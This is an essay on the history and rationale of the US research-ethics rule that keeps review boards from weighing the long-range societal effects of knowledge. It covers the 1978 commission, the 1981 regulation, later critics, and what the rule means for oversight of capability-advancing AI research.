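# Why research ethics review leaves out the societal effects of knowledge, and what review of frontier AI research can learn

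## What research ethics review covers and what it leaves out

An institutional review board (IRB) is a local committee that must approve covered research on people before it starts. In the United States, many universities and hospitals run their own boards. Members read each proposed study and can ask the researchers for changes or refuse permission. Nearly everything they check concerns the participants. Under federal rules, they should not consider what society may later do with the findings. This exclusion has drawn new attention because artificial intelligence projects can have very large consequences for the public without involving any research participants.

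The Common Rule is the regulation that federal departments share for research with human subjects. They published it in 1991 and revised it in 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists about twenty departments and agencies that follow it, from the Department of Defense to the National Science Foundation. The Food and Drug Administration has parallel rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO, Congress's auditor, counted about 2,300 boards under some 1,800 organizations, most of them at universities. Independent boards, which belong to no research institution, reviewed 48 percent of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

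### Which studies need approval, and what they must pass

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. Whether a project counts as human subjects research usually depends on two definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). "Research" means a systematic investigation that aims at generalizable knowledge, so a hospital checking its own waiting times is probably not doing research. A "human subject" is a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. This includes people whose blood is drawn, people who are interviewed, and people whose medical files are read with their names still attached.

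Some studies meet both definitions but are exempt. Many surveys are exempt, provided the answers could not harm the people who gave them or the researcher records them anonymously. Secondary research on public information is also exempt, even when the information identifies people.

A board has at least five members, including someone who works mainly in science, someone who does not, and someone with no other tie to the institution. A study that goes to the full board needs approval from a majority of the members present. The board may approve a study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher reply. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overrule a rejection.

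The board can approve a study only if it meets every criterion on a short list. First, the researchers must have minimized the risks to subjects, for instance by taking samples during a procedure the patient needs anyway. The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to any benefits subjects can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. The board counts only the risks that the research adds, so it leaves out the dangers of chemotherapy if a cancer patient would have had that treatment outside the study.

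Researchers must select subjects fairly, taking particular care with people who are easily pressured, such as prisoners and children. Subjects must give informed consent, though a board may waive this for low-risk studies that couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where it matters, researchers also need a plan to monitor incoming data for signs of harm and keep it confidential.

The exclusion clause is part of the test that weighs risks against benefits, at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2). In weighing risks, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as possible effects on public policy, to be part of its responsibility. The clause comes from a national commission's 1978 recommendation, and the 2017 revision left it intact. The Justice Department's older copy of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval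 of research*, uses nearly the same words.

The clause limits what a board may count as a risk, but the board may still count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favor. It can therefore consider the cures a study may lead to without considering the misuse it may lead to. The clause applies only to the board, so universities, funders and companies can still ask about consequences themselves. Stanford University has a process for doing so for certain grants.

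### Conduct risk and societal effects

Conduct risk is the risk of harm from carrying out a study. Societal effects are the consequences, for groups or for society, of what people later do with the knowledge a study produces. Downstream harms are the harmful societal effects.

Gene therapy shows the difference between conduct risk and societal effects. Some trials use a virus to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. The patient may shed that virus, and a relative or a nurse may pick it up. This is conduct risk, even though the person who falls ill never enrolled in the trial. If the trial succeeds, clinics might ten years later sell the same technique to wealthy parents who want taller children. The trial itself exposed no one to that use, so it is a societal effect, and the clause excludes it from the board's review.

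The virus example comes from *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), whose advice HHS does not have to follow. The committee found that the regulations barely address risks to people outside a study. It recommended that boards consider such risks when they are more than minimal, and many boards already do. Conduct risk therefore covers harm from doing the research, whether to participants or to other people, while societal effects come from using its results.

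In PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, writing as head of a research-ethics association, compared two risks of AI research. The first is a conduct risk, that someone might identify the people whose records were used to train an algorithm. Hurley noted that observers consider this risk rather low. The larger risk is to the people on whom the algorithm is later used. Hurley's example was a program that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for more intensive care. Its designers used past spending on a patient to measure medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so had spent less, which led the program to underestimate their need. A board that considered only the people in the training records could have missed this harm.

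The boundary is unclear in some cases, such as when a study's findings are unfavorable to the group its participants come from. The National Academies' *Regulatory History* uses such findings to illustrate the kind of harm that the 1978 commission wanted boards to disregard. Yet SACHRP included stigma from research results among the harms that boards should try to reduce. The word "long-range" may reconcile the two positions, since stigma can arise the week a paper is published, while a change in the law may take decades. But the regulation doesn't define "long-range", so boards have to decide for themselves what it covers.

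### Why most AI research never faces the question

Capability-advancing research is AI research that the researchers expect to produce a more capable model or a faster way of making one, whatever their motive. It includes developing a new training method or doing a training run larger than any before it, but not studying how nurses use an existing chatbot.

*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, is a typical example. The researchers filled in a standard checklist and answered "NA" (not applicable) to the item on risks to study participants and IRB approval, explaining that the work involved no crowdsourcing or human subjects. Judging by the checklist, that answer was correct, since they were training a model and had no participants to ask for consent.

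The first reason AI research escapes review is that much of it has no human subjects in the regulatory sense, even though models learn from text and images that people made. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) explains that, under the current rule, a study of such data needs review only if the data are not publicly available, the investigator can readily tell whose data they are, and no other privacy regime, such as the federal law on health records, already covers them. Only a subset of studies meets all three conditions. The committee expected that even these would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for a lighter procedure, in which a single experienced reviewer can approve the work, and very likely for a waiver of consent as well.

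Some boards rule projects out earlier, based on the word "about" in the definition of a human subject. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reported that the boards at Stanford do not count a project as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behavior. Most AI research at the university therefore went ahead without IRB review. SACHRP disliked that reading and did not think the drafters had intended it. The disagreement changes little in practice, because a board that accepted SACHRP's view would often find the same project exempt.

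The Common Rule generally does not cover a company's research if the company pays for it without federal support and has no product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, even when people take part in the research.

The second reason applies when research does involve human subjects. For example, a federally funded team might recruit five hundred volunteers to argue with a chatbot about politics, in order to train a more persuasive one. An IRB would ask whether the volunteers understood that they were talking to a machine, whether the conversations might distress them, and who could read the transcripts. But it could approve the study without considering how a highly persuasive chatbot might affect an election, because the clause excludes the effects of applying the knowledge gained.

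Boards seem to read the clause this strictly. SACHRP called it a prohibition, even though it uses "should" and the approval tests use "shall". The committee expected most boards to read it as ruling out protection against group harms, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. This was the judgment of experienced people rather than a survey result, but Bernstein and colleagues described current practice at university boards similarly.

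Removing one of the two reasons would leave the other in place. If Congress deleted the exclusion clause, the paper on training models to reason would still have no human subjects, so no board would review it. If Congress instead widened the definition of a human subject to include everyone whose writing appears in a training set, boards would review a great deal of AI research. They would ask about privacy and consent, but the clause would still keep them from asking what the finished model might do. The change now under discussion in Washington is of this second kind, because it concerns the people in the data. Amanda Sarata, a health-policy specialist, suggested in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that policymakers might consider whether the rule gives enough protection to people whose identifiable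 information is used to develop AI.

Companies, university researchers and funders therefore decide whether capability-advancing research proceeds. In an AI company, the leadership chooses what to build and how much computing power to spend on it. Safety teams test models and advise, but their authority depends on the company's own procedures. In universities, researchers mostly decide for themselves, provided they can find the money, so funders come closest to being gatekeepers. Bernstein and colleagues called funding "a rare moment of institutional leverage" and built the Stanford process around it. No federal rule gives an outside committee the power over this work that an IRB has over a drug trial or a survey that asks teenagers about their drinking.

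Why did the people who wrote the rules for research on humans exclude societal effects, and how much of their reasoning did they write down? A common explanation is that they feared that if reviewers judged consequences, approvals would become political contests or reviews would never finish. Some institutions have since reviewed consequences anyway, so we can ask whether that fear came true. The answer bears on how AI companies and research funders should decide whether work that makes AI more capable goes ahead.

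## How the exclusion was written, 1974 to 1981

The exclusion clause started as a sentence of commentary in a 1978 report and became federal regulation in January 1981. Its wording is easy to follow through the Federal Register, where the government publishes proposed and final rules, but the reasons for it are much harder to find.

Review boards existed before the clause. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, by the historian Zachary Schrag (2009), traces the first federal requirement for boards outside the government to February 1966, when the Surgeon General told recipients of Public Health Service grants that colleagues at their institution must review a study to protect its participants. In July 1972 a reporter revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the same service had watched the effects of syphilis on 399 Black men for forty years without offering them treatment. Congress began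 debating bills to control medical research. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW, renamed Health and Human Services in 1980) feared that a new agency would take over this oversight, so it hurried out a regulation in May 1974. Charles McCarthy, an official who later led the redrafting, conceded that the rush had left the rules flawed.

HEW had proposed that regulation in October 1973. Under the proposal, a board would weigh the risks to an individual against the benefits to that person or the importance of the knowledge. A person was at risk if they might suffer physical, psychological or social injury "as a consequence of participation as a subject". So from the beginning, HEW tied risk to taking part in a study. But "social injury" was open to interpretation, since a study that embarrasses a whole group also embarrasses the members who took part in it.

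In July 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created the National Commission. Its members were physicians, scientists, lawyers and ethicists, along with Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission surveyed review board members, investigators and subjects at 61 institutions, held three public hearings on the boards, and finished its report on them in September 1978.

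### From comment to regulation

The National Commission's *Report and Recommendations: Institutional Review Boards* (1978) consists of numbered recommendations, each followed by a comment. Recommendation 4 listed what a board must find before it approves a study. Part (D), the test of risks against benefits, did not mention long-range effects.

In its comment on part (D), the commission told boards to count only risks and benefits "that may result from the conduct of the research". This excluded the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. The commission's example was an effect on "public policy affecting a segment of the population".

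The commission said such consequences might instead be relevant to an institution's own policy decision about whether to approve the research there. The board could advise the institution's authorities in these cases.

Suppose researchers wanted to test whether a state could cut housing payments to disabled tenants without causing more evictions. Under the commission's scheme, the board would consider what might happen to the tenants in the study. The university's president could ask whether the university wanted to help make the case for the cut, and the board could offer an opinion. The president could then turn down the study even if the board had found it acceptable for the tenants.

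The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) gave the government's first full response in *Proposed Regulations Amending Basic HEW Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (1979), which answered the recommendations one at a time. On parts (A) to (D) of Recommendation 4, HEW wrote only that it would implement them "in their entirety". Members of the public later responded to the exclusion as one of the proposed requirements, so HEW seems to have moved the sentence from the comment into the rule by then. HEW did not explain the move in its response, although it explained several smaller decisions. For example, it declined to require liability protection for board members because it knew of no negligence case that had named one as a defendant.

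The Department of Health and Human Services' *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (1981) set the final text of the exclusion. The regulations made advice from a commission's report part of the conditions for approving research. The department also made three changes to the commission's wording.

The 1981 version shortened the commission's 1978 example to "the possible effects of the research on public policy", dropping the words about a segment of the population. This probably made little difference to what boards could consider, because the clause covers long-range effects in general and public policy is only an illustration. But it removed the best clue to what the commission had in mind. The 1978 example concerns a policy that affects some people more than others, which suggests the commission was thinking of harm to groups. A reader who has only the 1981 version would more likely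 think of public policy in general.

The department also dropped "the conduct of" from the sentence before the exclusion, so that boards were to consider risks that "may result from the research". In the commission's version, that sentence had already limited boards to what happens while the research is being done, and the exclusion merely applied that limit. The department's wording is looser and could cover a change in welfare law that follows from a study's findings. Only the exclusion clause prevents boards from considering such a change.

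The largest cut was the institution's role. Its officials kept a general power to turn down research that a board had approved, and the regulation does not stop them from doing so because they dislike the likely consequences. But HHS spelled out that power in answer to commentators who wanted to make sure that officials could not overrule a board's rejection, and did not connect the power with societal effects. The regulation also has no equivalent of the commission's sentence about the board advising the institution. A university could learn from the 1978 comment, but not from the regulation, that the question of consequences was now its own to consider.

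HHS may not have noticed how much it had left out. When it summarized the commission's recommendations in 1981, it put the exclusion in parentheses inside the recommendation on risks and benefits, as if the commission had placed it there, and omitted the rest of the passage. The page references after the summary skip page 56180 of the Federal Register, where both the exclusion and the institution's role appear. The summary condenses a long report, and nothing in it suggests that HHS meant to mislead. Still, anyone who relied on it would have thought the commission had recommended an unqualified exclusion.

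### What the department said to its critics

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received more than 500 public comments on the commission's report and the 1979 proposal. Over a third of the commentators wrote about the requirements for review and approval, but very few mentioned the exclusion. HHS reported that a few found it unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed that boards should not consider long-range effects. The department's summary gives no arguments from the supporters.

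The department acknowledged the confusion and wrote that it had clarified its intent. It then advised boards to consider the risks and benefits of conducting the research, and not the possible long-range effects on public policy. This advice restated the rule and did not answer commentators who had wondered why a board should ignore such effects.

HHS's reply also made the scope of the exclusion a little less clear. In the reply, HHS mentioned only effects on public policy, but in the list of decisions that follows, it excluded all long-range effects of applying the knowledge and gave no example. The regulation, whose wording binds boards, excludes long-range effects and gives effects on public policy as an example.

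The missing reason is more telling because HHS explained most of its other choices in the same few pages. The commission had wanted boards to check that a study's methods suited its aims. Many commentators objected, some because they thought boards lacked the expertise and such checks could subvert academic freedom. HHS withdrew the requirement, explaining that peer review already checked methods. It kept continuing review, despite complaints about "make-work", because a board has to stay informed about a study's progress to protect the people in it. One commentator complained that weighing risks against benefits required a value judgment, which different boards would make differently. HHS replied that the weighing was necessary and also helped a board decide what information subjects needed.

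The most likely reason for the silence is that hardly anyone had asked about the exclusion clause. The controversies of 1979 and 1980 were about whether boards should review research that HHS did not fund, and whether they should review surveys and interviews. Commentators raised the First Amendment in the argument over funding, and some called compulsory review a prior restraint. Someone could have used the same argument to defend the clause as a protection for free inquiry, but according to the department, commentators directed it at other provisions.

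### A separate study of social implications

The wording of the 1974 Act could explain the exclusion without any quarrel over academic freedom. In section 212, Congress required institutions to set up boards "to protect the rights of the human subjects of such research". A commission that took this purpose literally would have had little reason to make boards responsible for anyone else.

Congress did consider the social consequences of research. In section 203 of the same Act, it told the National Commission to carry out a "special study" of what advances in biomedical and behavioral research meant for ethics, society and the law. The idea came from resolutions that Senator Walter Mondale sponsored in 1968 and 1971. The commission's findings appear in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979).

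The study had three parts. A panel of 121 consultants answered successive rounds of questionnaires by mail between February and August 1976, seeing the others' views before each new round. Interviewers surveyed a random sample of 1,679 adults. Twenty-five scientists and scholars also met for four days to discuss case studies. The three parts had broadly similar results. Most people thought that research since the Second World War had done more good than harm, and there was no significant support for anything like a moratorium.

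The commission nevertheless recommended a national advisory body to anticipate the effects of new research on individuals and society and to encourage public debate. The dispute over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, had surprised almost everyone, including the scientists closest to the work. The new body would leave such issues for others to settle and would "help society to decide who should decide them". Health professionals were not to dominate it, and no government agency or private institution was to control it.

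The same commission, working under the same Act, told local boards not to consider long-range effects and proposed a national body to study them. This looks like a division of labor, and it fits the commission's 1978 comment, which treated societal effects as a fair question for someone other than the board. The commission probably planned the two together, but this is an inference, because the special study does not mention review boards and the comment on Recommendation 4 does not mention the special study.

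Officials had earlier considered dividing review between the funding agencies and local committees. In November 1973 the National Institutes of Health published a draft policy for research on people with a limited ability to consent, such as children, prisoners and patients in mental institutions. Boards at the funding agencies would judge a project's "societal acceptability in relation to scientific value". Local committees would check whether the consent of each subject, or of those acting for the subject, was reasonable and valid. The precedent is only partial, because the draft was not department policy and its social judgments were meant to protect the subjects. They concerned, for example, how much risk to a child society should accept for the sake of science, rather than what society might later do with the results.

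The National Commission's argument for local review boards also supports the exclusion. It preferred them to regional or national ones because of their "greater familiarity with the actual conditions surrounding the conduct of research". Board members who work near a laboratory may well know whether its staff rush patients through the consent form, but they have no comparable advantage in predicting what Congress will do with a finding. The commission did not draw this conclusion, though its members plausibly could have.

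### The political explanation

The claim that the drafters feared politics comes mainly from Robert Schwartz, a law professor who thought the clause was a mistake. In 1983 he linked the clause to the dispute over race and IQ and to a wish to keep boards from becoming partisan. The dispute had flared up in 1969, when Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, published an article suggesting that genes might explain part of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans. Jensen began from the claim that extra schooling for disadvantaged children had apparently failed.

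Research of this kind fits the commission's example well. A Black child who takes an IQ test with a parent's permission runs very little risk. Critics object that politicians may use the results to cut programs that other Black children depend on. A review board allowed to consider this harm would have to judge how likely the cuts were and how bad they would be, and its members would probably disagree much as voters did.

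In the early 1970s, the committee that reviewed human research at Berkeley adopted a policy that allowed it to treat damage to a social group's reputation as a risk. This is close to what the commission later told boards not to do. The timing and subject make Berkeley a plausible influence, but the commission did not name the university in its comment.

A dispute at Harvard Medical School is weaker evidence. Researchers there were screening newborn boys for an extra Y chromosome, which some scientists then associated with crime, and following the development of those who had it. In the mid-1970s, critics argued that the study would spread the idea of a criminal chromosome, which is a societal effect. They also argued that parents who knew about the chromosome might come to expect the worst of their sons. A board could still consider that harm under the exclusion clause, because it would fall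 on the participants themselves. The episode shows how heated such disputes could become, but it is a poor example of a partisan board stopping research, because Harvard let the study continue and the screening ended after public pressure on the researchers.

Phrases like "a segment of the population" also fit other studies. The government was then paying for large experiments on welfare and health services, and the commission had ordered papers on the ethics of social experimentation. In its 1979 proposal, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare offered the public two alternative lists of research to exempt from review. Both began with large-scale research on the effects of proposed social or economic change. Officials who wanted boards to leave such experiments alone would have had reason to like the exclusion clause even if they never thought about race and IQ.

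The exclusion puzzled Robert Veatch, a bioethicist who examined the new regulation in 1981. He was well placed to know whether people in the field commonly understood it as a response to Berkeley or to Jensen. One person's puzzlement is weak evidence, but it suggests that the motive was not obvious even when the rule was new.

Social scientists provide better evidence that people feared review boards would act politically, a concern they had raised since the requirement for review began. Schrag found that in June 1966 a group consulted by the National Institutes of Health warned that factions within a faculty might use review for their own ends. That August, the Society for the Study of Social Problems worried that local committees would be too sensitive to "political and personal considerations". The American Sociological Association warned that a local committee might be incompetent or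 biased. The Public Health Service still extended review to the social sciences in December 1966. In 1972 the sociological association's executive director still worried that review could become a "political football".

The best-known opponents came later. In 1975 the review board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a political scientist not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing. The decision outraged a colleague, Ithiel de Sola Pool, who turned against the whole review system. He found an ally in Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board. Pattullo accepted that social research could hurt people, but considered most such harm "the necessary price for a free society". He proposed ending compulsory review of studies of competent adults, so long as the researchers did not deceive them, intrude on their persons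 or withhold resources they needed or were used to having. By November 1979, twelve scholarly and education associations had endorsed his proposal.

This campaign helps explain why the final regulation exempted most surveys and interviews, but it explains much less about the exclusion clause. The commission finished its comment in September 1978, before Pool and Pattullo organized against the 1979 proposal. They also wanted many studies to escape review altogether, while the clause only limits what a board may consider when it reviews a study. In the case of the busing research, the MIT board feared that prosecutors might use the interviews against the people interviewed, and did not object to the research's political effects. That is a conduct risk, so the exclusion clause would have left the board free to say no for the same reason.

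The earlier warnings could have influenced the commission, since they were more than a decade old by 1978. Social scientists also complained to it directly, and Schrag reports that every sociologist who testified at its 1977 hearings had reservations about review or opposed it outright. The commission mostly ignored them. It then proposed a definition of human subjects research so broad that, on Schrag's reading, almost any university researcher who questioned living people would have needed approval. Because the commission gave so little weight to the social scientists' main demand, it probably did not write the exclusion to please them.

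The commission's special study complicates the usual explanation, because nothing in it suggests that the members thought the consequences of research were too political for anyone to review. The commission wanted someone to identify and assess new developments "before they arouse public alarm and political passions". It also hoped that an independent body could work free of "customary institutional and political constraints". So the members knew that the consequences of research could become a political fight, and they may have preferred to keep local boards out of it. But their stated remedy was for a suitable body to examine those consequences earlier and in public.

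### How strong the evidence is

There is strong evidence that the exclusion was deliberate. The commission illustrated it with an example and said who might consider the consequences instead. Officials then put it in the regulation and kept it after commentators asked them to delete it. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), staff from several federal agencies had met every week since April 1980 to go through the material, so the drafters had time to reconsider. The secretary who signed the regulation may have known less about it. McCarthy recalled presenting the package in the last weeks of the Carter administration as "Diminished Regulations", expecting that nobody there would read past the title. There is no comparable evidence that anyone deliberately removed the institution's role. HHS could have rejected the idea, thought that the general power to refuse research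 already covered it, or accidentally dropped it while shortening the text.

The claim that fear of politics caused the exclusion is an inference. Schwartz's account is plausible, and Berkeley's policy shows that the problem was real enough for someone to want to prevent it. But the commission did not give this reason in its comment, nor did HEW or HHS when responding to the recommendation and to the public. The purpose that Congress set for the boards, together with the separate national study, could explain the clause almost as well. Both explanations could be true, and different members may have had different reasons in mind. The commission deliberated in public, so the records of its meetings are the most likely place to find a direct statement of the motive.

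## The case for keeping societal effects out of review

The drafters of the exclusion clause recorded few reasons for it, but others have since offered some. The fullest defense is in *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, which the staff of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) wrote in 2001 after meeting with six scholarly associations. Lawyers and scientists who think review boards have too much power have added arguments, usually while criticizing some other part of the system.

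### Whether a board can foresee the effects

A board that counted downstream harms would have to predict who will use a finding, what they will do with it and how much damage will follow. The AAUP's staff listed ordinary research topics that could influence policy, including homicide rates in large cities and the religious beliefs of federal judges. Suppose a study shows that murders in one city cluster on a few blocks. The mayor might send more police there, pay for summer jobs, or do nothing. The board could not learn the mayor's choice from the research plan, so it would have to guess, and then decide whether extra police would be a harm.

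Even harms to participants can be hard to predict. A board can find out how often drawing blood injures people, but as the AAUP pointed out, it usually has no such figures for psychological, social or economic harm. If members cannot say how likely an interview is to upset the participant, they will probably be even less able to predict how a journal article will affect a legislature ten years later.

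Mistaken refusals are also hard to detect. People can see the mistake when a board approves a study and the findings do damage, but when it stops a study that would have done good, nobody sees the findings, so the board never learns that it was wrong.

The argument that boards can't forecast the effects of knowledge applies to good effects too. When boards weigh the importance of the knowledge, they are partly forecasting what people will do with it. The AAUP's staff called this a "baffling assignment" and considered judgments of importance "highly speculative". Anyone who wants boards to ignore possible misuse because they can't forecast it should also want them to ignore promised cures.

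The best reply to the argument from competence is that some effects are easy to foresee because the researchers intend them. If a team sets out to build a chatbot that changes voters' minds, reviewers can see that a political campaign might use it. Boards can also consult outside experts when their members lack the necessary knowledge. So the argument is strong against having boards guess at remote effects, but much weaker against having them ask about a use the researchers have in mind.

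### Who is responsible for the use

A finding leads to a benefit cut or a weapon only when someone decides to use it, and defenders of the clause think that person should answer for the result. A legislator who votes to cut housing payments knows the size of the cut and the state of the budget, hears from tenants, and can lose the next election. The researchers who measured evictions years earlier had none of this information. Controlling how findings are used, rather than whether the research is done, also keeps them available for other purposes, such as showing which tenants need more help.

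The AAUP's staff wrote that local boards were the wrong place to debate what research meant for policy, and that the debate should in any case happen after the research, when there would be findings to discuss.

Russell Warne, a former psychology professor, accepted in The College Fix's *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to 'cultural appropriateness'* (2026) that social research can hurt people, but said that society already deals with such harm through "civil lawsuits and criminal charges". His remark was about harm to participants, and it applies only partly to societal effects, because a group harmed by a change in public opinion, unlike a participant, does not know whom to sue.

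Critics of the argument can accept that the user is responsible but deny that this absolves the researcher. If a locksmith published a way to open every front door in town, most people would think the locksmith should have considered the risk of burglary first, even though others would commit the burglaries. The argument is stronger when the knowledge can cause harm only through the decisions of a few identifiable people, such as legislators, than when anyone who reads a paper can apply it at home.

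### Prior approval and free inquiry

In *The New Censorship* (2004), the law professor Philip Hamburger compared review boards with the Star Chamber, an English royal court that in the seventeenth century made people get permission before printing a book. He argued that the First Amendment generally forbids the government to license speech or the press, however good its motives. The government may license conduct and products, as when the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug. But a professor needs a board's permission to ask people about their political opinions, and Hamburger considered that permission a license to speak.

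Hamburger called this a new censorship because it is so mild. The government mostly attaches conditions to research money rather than ordering anyone to submit to review, and universities set up the boards and enforce the rules themselves. Protecting research subjects is also popular, which in Hamburger's view helps explain why officials and board members have tended to dismiss the constitutional question.

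Researchers had raised the constitutional objection long before. In 1979 Pool, the political scientist who turned against the review system after the busing dispute at MIT, described the proposed federal rules as "grossly improper and unconstitutional". One group told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that failing to exempt all social science from review would be a prior restraint on inquiry, meaning the government would be stopping speech before it happened. Another commentator thought that defining "research" to include biography violated the First Amendment, or at least academic freedom.

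HHS replied that the definition did not violate investigators' rights, because the regulation exempted research with little or no risk to subjects. It added that it had received no evidence that review had unduly hampered the riskier kinds of social research. These answers narrowed the dispute but did not settle whether the government may require permission for an interview at all.

These objections were to review itself, but they have more force against a board that judges the societal consequences of research. A board that asks whether an interview might get someone fired is concerned with what happens to that person. It comes much closer to censorship if it asks whether the published findings might turn voters against immigration, because it is then concerned with what readers will come to believe.

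The AAUP's staff took a similar position. They argued that prior review does not always violate academic freedom, because scholars have no right to unconditional federal money, and those who work without it still have a professional duty not to harm their subjects. But they thought a board would threaten academic freedom if it tried to ban research it found offensive, such as work on abortion or on race and intelligence. Hamburger gave the funding argument little weight. He thought that when the government chooses which projects to fund, it is deciding what to do itself, which has little bearing on whether it may set up a licensing system for everyone at a university.

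The AAUP became more critical in *Research on Human Subjects*, by a 2006 subcommittee under the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The subcommittee objected to the basic test in the federal rules, under which board members judge for themselves the risks and value of a colleague's research and can forbid it if they think the value doesn't justify the risks. "There could hardly be a more obvious potential threat to academic freedom," it wrote. It accepted that review might have protected people in dangerous medical studies, though it knew of no empirical research on the benefits of review.

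A lawsuit in Tennessee may test the constitutional claim. Idil Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology at the state university, planned to interview Ethiopian domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. She alleges that the review board repeatedly made her revise the project and asked for letters on its "cultural appropriateness". In the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), she asks a federal court to stop what she considers a violation of her freedom of speech. The Federalist Society lists Hamburger as the alliance's chief executive, so the lawsuit comes partly from the same source as the theory.

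The University of Tennessee's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) is the best current reply to that theory. The university's lawyers argued that the board regulates conduct, and that the purpose and risk of the research trigger review, not anything Issak might write. If someone had already collected the interviews and removed the names, she could base a dissertation on them without the board's approval. The lawyers also described a serious risk to the workers. Immigrants in the Emirates depend on their employers for permission to stay, and Issak wanted to study how these women resist their employers.

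That defense would be much harder to make if the board reviewed societal effects. The university can say it is protecting the women because its board asks what might happen to them. If the board had refused the project because readers might draw the wrong lesson about migration, its decision would have depended on the project's message. So the lawyers defending review have a good reason to want the exclusion clause, though they did not mention it.

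The law professor Chung-Lin Chen took a middle position that fits this reading. Chen argued that the federal rules amount to a content-based prior restraint because they give boards so much discretion, but that the rules would be constitutional if they gave boards narrower powers. With that change, Chen would have extended review to research without federal funding.

The court has set the Tennessee trial for May 2027. Issak's lawyers rely on *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which the Supreme Court held 8–1 in 2026 that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy regulated speech rather than conduct. According to The College Fix, the lawyers think the same reasoning should cover research that consists of talking to people.

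Even if Issak wins, the constitutional argument has limits. The First Amendment restrains the government, including public universities. A private company that reviews its own research is choosing what to work on, not licensing anyone's speech. Under Hamburger's contrast with drug approval, the government may still license things that are not speech, and a lawyer could argue that training an AI model is more like making a product than conducting an interview.

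### Who should settle disputed questions

A study might show that waiting periods reduce the number of women who have abortions. If that finding led to new waiting periods, one member of a review board might regard them as a harm, while another would welcome them. To decide whether the study's effects on society were good or bad, the board's unelected members would have to take a side on abortion. Refusing the study would also deprive both sides of evidence for the public debate.

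The AAUP's staff expected that boards making such predictions would almost certainly end up in political controversies, "to the detriment of the research and of their own credibility". Boards need credibility because they depend on researchers' cooperation, and a researcher who thinks the members are acting on their politics has less reason to tell them about a danger to participants.

Researchers also have little recourse against a board's decision. The 2006 subcommittee complained that federal rules don't provide for appeals, and that for federally funded work an appeal would have to go to another board. The members knew of no institution that had formally arranged for one. Review boards also don't have to face voters after a bad decision, as a legislature does when it sets abortion policy.

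The strongest reply to this argument is that unelected people already make these choices. Foundation officers decide which studies to pay for, and companies decide which technologies to develop, often with the consequences in mind. Even the National Commission suggested leaving societal effects to the institution's own authorities, who are also unelected. If being unelected disqualifies a review board, it should disqualify a university president as well. The more specific worry is that a small committee could block research and no one could overrule it. An institution could reduce that worry by allowing appeals or by limiting the committee to advice.

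### Whether boards would agree

Different boards would also reach different decisions about the same study. If one university's board feared the political effects of studies of policing and another's did not, a researcher's freedom to do the research would depend on where they worked. Researchers would have trouble predicting what they were allowed to study, and some would avoid the subject.

Boards already disagree about simpler matters than societal effects. The 2006 AAUP subcommittee described an observational study of medical treatment for substance abuse that needed approval from nine boards. The approvals took nearly eighteen months and 17 percent of the research budget. Boards asked for changes to the wording and layout of forms, and whenever one board wanted a change, the others had to approve it. The researchers said the protocol ended up substantially the same, and they could see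 no added protection for the patients.

This is one example, told by people who had suffered from the process. It also predates a change to the Common Rule, which since 2020 has required most federally funded studies at multiple American sites to use a single board. That prevents disputes among nine boards over one consent form, but it doesn't make different boards treat similar studies alike.

Defenders of wider review can answer that any judgment involves some inconsistency. HHS accepted this in 1981, when it kept the requirement to weigh risks against benefits despite the same complaint. Judges also give different sentences for similar crimes, and governments respond with guidelines and appeals instead of abolishing sentencing. But guidelines need some agreement about what counts as harm. Two boards can agree that a broken arm is bad for a participant but may never agree on whether a smaller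 welfare program is bad for a country. Written guidance would therefore help less with societal effects than with conduct risk.

### What today's critics of review boards want

*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed current proposal, a set of ten principles for universities to adopt, called the Mudd Code. Boards would record their deliberations and open them to the public, identify reviewers by name, and finish each review quickly, with a suggested standard of three weeks. They would have to justify every demand by autonomy, beneficence or justice, the three principles of the National Commission's 1979 Belmont Report on research ethics. Research no riskier than daily life would fall outside their mandate, and they could not reopen scientific questions that peer reviewers had settled. Each board would also include a "science advocate" to speak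 for the value of the research.

The authors quote the exclusion clause and complain that boards ignore it, though none of the ten principles restates it. They cite the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman, who interviewed board members and found that some considered long-term social harms despite the regulation. SACHRP, the federal advisory committee, expected most boards to treat the clause as a prohibition, which seems to conflict with Klitzman's finding. Both could be right, since a member may know that the clause forbids an objection and still let the objection influence a vote.

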